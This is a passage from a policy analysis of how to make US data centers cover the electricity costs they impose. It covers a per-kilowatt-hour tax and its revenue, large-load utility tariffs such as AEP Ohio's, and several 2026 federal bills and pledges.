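Warren's supporters could answer that the current system is not neutral. A presentation from the Utah Legislature counts 38 states with tax incentives for data centers, 14 of which also exempt the electricity they use. Because 31 states require a minimum investment, a small company can pay sales tax on a server that a hyperscaler buys tax-free. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, reports that Texas, like Virginia, loses more than $1 billion a year to these incentives. Defenders of neutrality can partly answer this objection because they would give every business the same exemption.

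A price is misleading if it leaves out harm to other people. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) uses a simple economic model to show that existing electricity users are likely to lose at first when data centers arrive. Those users recover later only if the data centers pay for the capacity they need and don't have too much bargaining power. Where data centers don't pay, a charge equal to the unpaid cost would make the market work better, and neutrality is no reason to oppose it.

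That argument supports charging everyone who causes the harm, including smelters, and so does the argument about pollution. HEC Paris, a French business school, describes a study that values the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide at $200. At that value, a gas plant that emits 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour would do 8 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, seven times Virginia's tax. The damage is the same whether the power runs a chatbot or a steel mill, so a carbon tax would be fairer than a tax on data centers.

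### How much the tax would raise

At Virginia's rate, every 200 billion kilowatt-hours would raise $2.2 billion, or about $17 for each of roughly 130 million US households. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and will use 464 billion in 2028. If use grows by the same percentage each year, the 2026 figure is about 298 billion.

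| Year | Electricity use, billion kilowatt-hours | Revenue at 1.1 cents | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 192 | $2.1 billion | $16 |
| 2026 (interpolated) | 298 | $3.3 billion | $25 |
| 2028 | 464 | $5.1 billion | $39 |
| 2030, main forecast | 649 | $7.1 billion | $55 |
| 2030, full range | 521 to 843 | $5.7 to $9.3 billion | $44 to $71 |

The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on how many AI chips companies install and how heavily they use them. Smith and colleagues' range is wide because it combines the most extreme assumptions, which are unlikely to all be right. These figures suggest that Salinas's estimate that her 1-cent tax would raise $1.76 billion a year is too low, because it implies that data centers would use less electricity than they did in 2024. On the same figures, her tax would raise about $3 billion in 2026.

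Companies can deduct the tax from their profits, so the government would collect less income tax from them. Congress's official estimators usually subtract about a quarter of an excise tax's revenue to account for effects like this, which would leave about $2.5 billion for 2026, or $19 per household. A tax on AI data centers alone would raise much less. Our World in Data estimates that they use about 2% of US electricity, compared with 5% for all data centers, so the $25 per household would fall to about $10, before subtracting a quarter.

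The programs on Warren's list would cost far more than the tax would raise. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a single-payer health system, one form of universal health care, would raise federal health spending by $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion in 2030. The tax would cover less than half of 1% of that. A jobs guarantee that employed a million people at $50,000 each would cost $50 billion a year, or seven times the tax's revenue in 2030. Free tuition for a million students at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion.

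Unemployment insurance is the only item on her list that the tax could noticeably improve. An extra $100 a week for a million unemployed people would cost $5.2 billion a year, about what the tax would raise in 2028. The money would also make a large difference to smaller programs. *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Salinas's office, says $352 million a year would more than double the funding of the Housing Trust Fund, which builds homes for the poorest households.

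### Ways to return the money

The best use of the revenue depends on whether Congress wants to share AI's gains or compensate people for higher bills. Here is what $3.3 billion a year could do:

| Use | What it buys | Who gets too little |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $25 per household | People whose bills rose most |
| Bill credits in PJM only | $121 per household | Customers elsewhere whose bills rose |
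| Aid to the poorest fifth | $126 per household | Middle-income families with high bills |
| New power plants | About 1,100 megawatts of gas | Anyone who needs help this year |
| General spending | Whatever Congress chooses | Possibly all electricity customers |

Equal payments are simple and treat AI as a shared national resource. Tom Steyer, a former candidate for governor of California, proposed similar payments funded by a token tax, according to CalMatters (2026). He modeled the idea on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a share of the state's oil revenue.

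Equal payments would be poorly targeted as compensation, though, because most of the money would go to places where data centers haven't raised bills. Suppose data centers raise bills only in PJM, by the $138 a year per household estimated earlier for 2025–26. PJM's roughly 27 million households would then pay about $3.7 billion more in total. Even if the tax raised that much, dividing it among all 130 million US households would give each about $29. A family in PJM would get back about a fifth of its loss, and families elsewhere would receive money although their bills hadn't risen.

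In general, if a share *s* of households bears all the harm, equal payments return only that share of each affected household's loss. A higher tax rate could make up the difference, but it would have to be almost five times as high, and about four-fifths of the money would still go to people with no loss. The study that HEC Paris describes suggests that the harm could be similarly concentrated in future. In its model, Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas account for two-thirds of the output that the rest of the economy loses, and wholesale electricity prices there rise by 20% to 40% if nobody builds new power plants.

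Bill credits could get the money to the people who need it, because utilities already know their customers. A fixed credit for each home is better than a discount on each kilowatt-hour, which would give the most to people with large houses and reward using more power. Renters whose landlords pay the electricity bill would need a separate payment. Shops, schools and factories also pay the higher prices but would get nothing from a household credit.

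Congress could distribute the money through the existing federal program that helps poor households with energy bills. The tax would nearly double the program's budget of about $4 billion a year. This would do the most good per dollar for families choosing between electricity and other necessities, but most affected customers would get no compensation.

Spending the money on power plants could eventually lower prices for everyone, though this would take a while in PJM. After the shortfall in its latest auction, PJM would need about 5,300 megawatts more before its demand curve began to lower the price. At $3,000 per kilowatt, that much gas capacity would cost about $16 billion, or nearly five years of revenue from the tax at its 2026 level. Data centers would also benefit from the new plants, so part of the tax would return to the companies that paid it.

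Local governments can give each person a larger benefit because fewer people share the money. Mecklenburg County, Virginia, used data center revenue to fund a "data center dividend" that cut the average household's taxes by almost $100, according to a document posted by WWALS (2026), a watershed conservation group. That is four times the national payment. But sending federal revenue to the places that host data centers would miss many of the people whose bills rise. EPRI expects data centers to use between 39% and 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, so Virginia would receive a large share, while a New Jersey family that paid the same capacity price could get almost nothing. Dividing the money according to how much data centers raised prices in each part of the grid would be fairer, though someone would have to estimate the increase every year.

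## Charging data centers through electricity rates

Regulators can keep many of a data center's costs off other customers' bills without a tax by changing the terms on which it buys electricity. This works best for the cost of lines and power plants that a utility builds for a particular site. It does much less to limit data centers' effect on the market price of power, which is the main way they have raised household bills in PJM. Congress made this approach national policy in a law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, with provisions meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

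### The terms of a large-load tariff

A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and conditions, and a large-load tariff sets special terms for customers with very high demand. E3 counts at least 38 new large-load tariffs between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them in the last two years.

AEP Ohio, a utility with about 1.5 million customers, has one of the best-known tariffs for data centers. In 2023 it stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio because they had requested more power than its transmission lines could carry. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered it to create a tariff for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts, over the objections of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had backed a rival proposal.

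The central term requires a data center to pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less. Suppose a company signs up for 300 megawatts, and the utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt. The company would owe at least $2.55 million a month, even if it used only 100 megawatts. If it paid only for the 100 megawatts it used, it would owe $1 million, and other customers might have to cover the rest of the cost of equipment built for 300.

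The minimum also discourages companies from asking for more power than they need. A company that signed up for 300 megawatts but needed only 200 would pay $6.6 million a year for 55 megawatts it didn't use.

The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years in which the data center builds up to its full demand. But a utility may recover the cost of a power line over 40 years. If it recovers an equal amount each year and the data center leaves after 12, 70% of the cost has yet to be recovered. Unless another customer wants the line by then, the utility's remaining customers could end up paying the rest.

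A company that cancels its project or can't meet its commitments owes an exit fee. In the example, a fee equal to three years of minimum payments would be about $92 million. Without a fee, a company could escape a 12-year commitment by closing the site in year five.

An exit fee is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt, and developers often set up a separate company for each data center. Utilities therefore ask for collateral, such as a cash deposit, a bank's promise to pay or a guarantee from the parent company. Data centers served by AEP Ohio must show they can meet their financial obligations. CoBank, which lends to rural utilities, thinks rules on collateral and early exit can matter as much as the price a data center pays, since they settle who loses money if a project fails.

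Finally, a utility can put data centers in a separate customer class. Suppose new substations for data centers cost $60 million a year. Factories that use the same amount of power as the data centers would pay half of that if the two shared a class, but the data centers would pay all of it if they had their own.

Oregon passed a law in 2025 that requires a separate rate class for data centers. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, calls Oregon a strong example and notes that large industrial users there had been paying about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid 20. The gap alone doesn't prove that households were subsidizing those users, since homes cost more to serve. A separate class makes any subsidy easier to detect, because the utility has to calculate the cost of serving data centers separately.

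### Results in Ohio and other states

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio reported that the data center demand waiting to connect had fallen from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Companies had apparently been requesting a lot of power they weren't prepared to pay for. The drop is useful because a utility that planned for 30,000 megawatts could have built far too much. But some companies may have gone to utilities with easier terms or decided to generate their own power, so the drop doesn't show how many of the projects were speculative. It also doesn't show that household bills fell.

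The tariff also covers only part of a data center's effect on bills. AEP Ohio delivers power but does not own the plants that generate it. Its customers get their electricity from suppliers that buy on PJM's market, and the minimum payment does not lower the price there.

A utility that owns power plants can recover their cost through its rates if it sets them high enough. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, analyzed 20 existing and proposed special rates for data centers in 16 states and suggested that they weren't nearly high enough to cover the cost of a new gas plant (Fortune, 2025).

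A plant that costs $3,000 per kilowatt must earn about $25 a month per kilowatt, before fuel, to return 10% a year. If a 300-megawatt data center pays $15 a month per kilowatt, someone else has to cover the remaining $36 million a year. Fortune concluded that other customers are likely paying for data centers' power. That is true where the utility has to build a plant, but a utility with spare plants can charge less than the cost of a new one and still make money. The analysis also predates many of the tariffs that E3 counted.

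State legislatures have started to set minimum standards. About a third of the data center energy laws states have passed in the current two-year cycle require data centers to pay for their own demand and any related grid expansion, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. McWard (2026) told Vermont's legislature in *Data Centers Electricity Payments* that Utah requires large customers to pay all reasonable added costs of serving them. Alabama's law has a similar standard but starts at 150 megawatts, six times AEP Ohio's threshold, and relies on the state commission to review each contract. Those reviews may protect few customers, since Martin and Peskoe found little analysis in reviews of this kind.

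### Costs that a tariff misses

A tariff works well for costs that appear in a utility's accounts, such as building a new substation, but not for a higher market price of electricity, because no single utility incurs that cost on the data center's behalf.

In the earlier auction example, one additional megawatt of demand raised the price of capacity from $50 to $300 per megawatt per day. A data center that needs that megawatt pays the full market price of $300 a day, but the buyers of the other 90 megawatts together pay $22,500 a day more than before. A tariff that charged the data center exactly what it cost to serve would leave that $22,500 on other customers' bills. It would also leave those customers paying more for energy if the data center's demand raised energy prices.

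Regulators could prevent the increase by making the data center bring its own supply. If it paid for a new plant that offered one megawatt at $50 or less, the price would stay at $50. Regulators could also require the data center to stop drawing from the grid when power is short, so that PJM would not need to buy capacity for it. But new gas turbines take years to arrive, and a data center that runs expensive chips has good reason to keep them running. Neither condition would change prices that PJM has already set.

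Tariffs also don't cover some transmission costs, because a tariff in Ohio can't change the share of a regional line's cost that PJM assigns to Maryland.

A tax on each kilowatt-hour that a data center uses would do better on some of these points and worse on others:

| Cost or aim | Large-load tariff | Electricity tax |
|---|---|---|
| Lines built for one site | Data center can pay in full | Money goes to the government, not the utility |
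| Plants built for one site | Data center can pay if the rate is high enough | Same problem |
| Costs left when a data center closes | Minimum payments or an exit fee | Tax stops |
| Higher capacity and energy prices | Little effect unless the site brings new supply | Helps if customers get the money |
| Sites that generate their own power | Usually outside the tariff | Can be taxed |
| A public share of AI's gains | None | Some |

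The difference is greatest when a data center closes. The company stops using electricity and so stops owing the tax, just when the utility's other customers face the cost of unused equipment. Under AEP Ohio's terms, the company would still owe money.

A tax has an advantage when data centers raise market prices, because Congress can decide who gets the revenue. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion in capacity costs to data centers for the year starting in June 2028. A national tax of about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise that much, based on the Berkeley laboratory's forecast of data centers' electricity use in 2028. But to offset those costs, Congress would have to send all the revenue to PJM's customers, so data centers in Texas would be paying for higher prices in New Jersey. A charge that applied only within PJM would be fairer.

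A tariff is a simpler way than a tax to recover the cost of power lines and plants. The data center pays the utility that spent the money, and regulators can take those payments into account when they set other customers' rates. Tax revenue would have to go through the Treasury before it reached the utility or its customers.

### What the companies promised

Technology companies have promised to pay many of these costs voluntarily. Warren and Senators Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal published the first replies to their inquiry in January 2026. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix said they would support separate rate classes for data centers. Google said it was paying for the capacity to meet its peak demand as well as for the electricity it used.

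Senator Elizabeth Warren's office described the companies' support for separate rate classes as a reversal, noting that Google had called a class for data centers "discriminatory" in December 2024. But Google was not one of the three companies the office named as supporters, so its objection suggests a split in the industry at least as much as a change of mind. The senators also pointed out that a separate class would not protect households from the cost of an abandoned data center, which is why AEP Ohio's tariff has the other terms.

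The companies did not answer the senators' questions about their contracts with utilities, including the rates they pay. Without those rates, outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its promise. Van Hollen has introduced a bill to make data centers cover the cost of the energy they need.

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, the companies announced a "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs would not raise household electricity costs. The group called the pledge a "constructive signpost" but noted that it did not directly change state or federal policy.

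In July, Trump announced that more than 200 governors, utilities, data center developers and others had signed the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The White House now lists more than 300 organizations and summarizes the pledge as a commitment by hyperscalers to pay for their power generation, delivery and grid upgrades.

That summary is a weaker promise than the March guarantee because it leaves out the effect on capacity prices. To keep the guarantee, a company in PJM would have to add enough supply to offset its demand or compensate the people whose bills rose.

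Worland (2026) points out in *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* that the pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. He thinks it is "just tinkering around the edges". The added signers could make it somewhat more useful, because a utility can write its promise into a tariff and a governor can ask the legislature for a law. But households would then be relying on the tariff or the law rather than the pledge.

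### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, led a bill to put parts of the pledge into law. The House passed it by 417 to 3 on 16 September under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026).

The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required state utility commissions to consider standards for making data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. Each commission would have had one year to begin its review and two years to finish it, and could then have decided to change nothing. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" an existing move toward large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

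The day after the House vote, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected. He said Congress needed to pass "real legislation, with real teeth" and asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead.

Heinrich's alternative would have required hyperscalers and other very large customers to pay for the grid infrastructure they need. In exchange, they would have received reliable transmission service (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who wants to tax away state incentives for data centers, objected to Heinrich's alternative and accused Democrats of obstruction.

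Republicans tried again to take up the House bill on 30 September, but the vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 they needed. Four Democrats voted in favor. John Thune, the Republican leader, said it was hard to see any reason to oppose the bill except to deny Republicans a win before the election. Schumer replied that Democrats wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

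Both sides had an election in mind. Husted was among the most vulnerable senators, and the bill would have given him something to show voters angry about their electricity bills. But the Democrats' objection was also correct, because the bill would not have required states to adopt anything. Thune could reasonably have answered that a weak law was better than none, and Husted said the bill was the only remaining option for lowering electricity prices.

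He was too pessimistic. On the day the vote failed, two Republican and two Democratic senators held a news conference on a much larger bill that would make the payments mandatory.

### The December 2026 law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mainly speeds up federal permits for power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and other infrastructure. Its data center provisions helped win support for the rest. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) quotes Jane Flegal, a former Biden official, as saying that some "teeth" on data center costs were "just table stakes to getting a deal done".

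The version the senators introduced would require data centers to pay for both a share of the existing transmission network and the new lines they need. For decades, federal policy had generally prevented utilities from charging a customer for both. Suppose a data center's share of the existing network is $20 million a year and the new lines cost $30 million. Under the old policy, the utility could collect at most $30 million. Under the bill, it would collect $50 million and use the extra $20 million to lower other customers' charges.

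New data centers of 20 megawatts or more would also have to pay the costs they add elsewhere in the power system, including generation, storage and local distribution. If they stopped buying electricity before the utility had recovered the cost of its infrastructure, they would keep paying for it. Utilities would have to obtain financial guarantees before building. AEP Ohio's exit fee and financial test serve the same purposes.

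State and federal regulators could charge a large data center more than the cost it adds and use the difference to reduce other customers' bills. In the PJM region, this might be the most important provision because it would let regulators compensate households for higher market prices. States could also require data centers to secure new power supplies or accept limits on their electricity use. But regulators may choose not to use these powers.

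*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the bill's transmission rules could collect $55 billion from data centers, $35 billion more than current policy. The researchers work for Grid Strategies, a consulting firm. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, supported the study. The $35 billion must be a total over many years, since it is more than US utilities have typically spent on transmission in a single year. Spread over ten years, it would be $3.5 billion a year, about what a national tax at Virginia's rate would raise in 2026. The money would go toward lowering transmission charges without Congress having to decide how to spend it.

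The industry was divided. An official who spoke anonymously to Harder complained of an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" and warned that stricter rules for data centers on the grid would encourage developers to leave it. Charging through rates does have this weakness, whereas a tax on all the electricity a data center used, whatever its source, would not reward a company for leaving. Amazon's director of energy policy was more positive and said the bill could speed up investment in power plants and transmission. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute gave it "mild support" despite his concern about singling out one industry.

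The Senate passed the permitting bill by 62 to 33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including Schumer, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Oregon's senators, Wyden and Jeff Merkley, had held up the vote while seeking amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land. Many of the Democrats who opposed the bill objected that it weakened environmental reviews, and some wanted to use their party's stronger position in the next Congress to pass a bill that did more for clean energy. Warren had voted against advancing the bill.

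Congress gave the legislation final approval at the start of December (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that developers would have to supply power for their data centers and ensure that the surrounding community "does not see an increase in electricity prices" (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026).

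Wright probably promised too much, because making data centers pay the costs they add doesn't necessarily keep prices from rising, and the law can't undo the capacity auctions PJM has already held. Much also depends on how regulators define an added cost. If they count only equipment, data centers in PJM could comply fully while households kept paying a higher capacity price. Counting the price increase as well could make the charges very large.

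Federal agencies must now put the law into effect, and Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects lobbying over what data centers pay for grid services. The law also gives the federal government more authority to approve large transmission projects, which Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued for in July on a panel that Worland moderated. He wanted lawmakers to redesign the electricity system while they had the chance, whereas Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, wanted states and utilities to quickly protect customers from data center costs. The law does some of both, but new transmission lines will take years to lower customers' bills.

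### Data centers that supply their own power

The GRID Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to find an alternative. It would also give consumers first priority on the grid and require data center operators to disclose their current and expected electricity use, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office.

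Ari Peskoe, who co-wrote the Harvard study of utility rates, told Axios approvingly that the bill "bans all new grid-connected industrial computing facilities". A utility can't shift a data center's costs to the public if it can't connect the data center, and regulators wouldn't have to work out who caused which cost. New off-grid data centers would also add nothing to PJM's demand forecast, so the bill could do more to limit capacity prices than any tariff that lets data centers connect.

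Critics worry about the bill's effect on projects already in development. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm, expected doubts about access to power to make lenders pull back, which could slow the United States in its competition with other countries. Craig Lawrence, an energy investor, questioned whether the bill was constitutional, since states regulate utilities, and thought courts would overturn it. Analysts at Capstone, a research firm, thought the bill would help independent power producers that were building new plants but expected hyperscalers to "staunchly oppose" it. Axios reported all three views in *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*.

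The bill could also be wasteful. A 100-megawatt data center that runs on 50-megawatt turbines needs a third turbine in case one breaks down, so it has to build 150 megawatts, 50% more than it uses. PJM needs only about 20% more capacity than its peak demand because thousands of plants back one another up. The bill would also work properly only if the private plants were new, because a data center that took over an existing plant would remove that plant's power from the grid.

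Other customers would lose the chance to benefit from a data center that pays more than it costs to serve. In the earlier example, one such data center cut everyone else's rate from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 7.

Existing data centers are a harder problem because utilities have already built plants and lines for them. If the data centers leave, the remaining customers could have to cover the cost, as in the earlier example of a data center that never opened. Hawley and Blumenthal promise that data centers will not raise consumers' prices, so either the departing companies or the utilities' shareholders would have to pay. An exit fee would make the companies pay, but a utility can't easily add one to a contract it has already signed.

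The GRID Act has not become law. Hawley and Mike Rounds were the only Republicans to vote against the permitting package in November, but they disagree about taxes. Rounds warned that taxing AI would drive it abroad, while Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" when Roll Call asked him about it. Hawley added that working people should have a say in whether data centers come to their towns and should be "protected from rate increases", so he seems to want that protection whether or not there is a tax.
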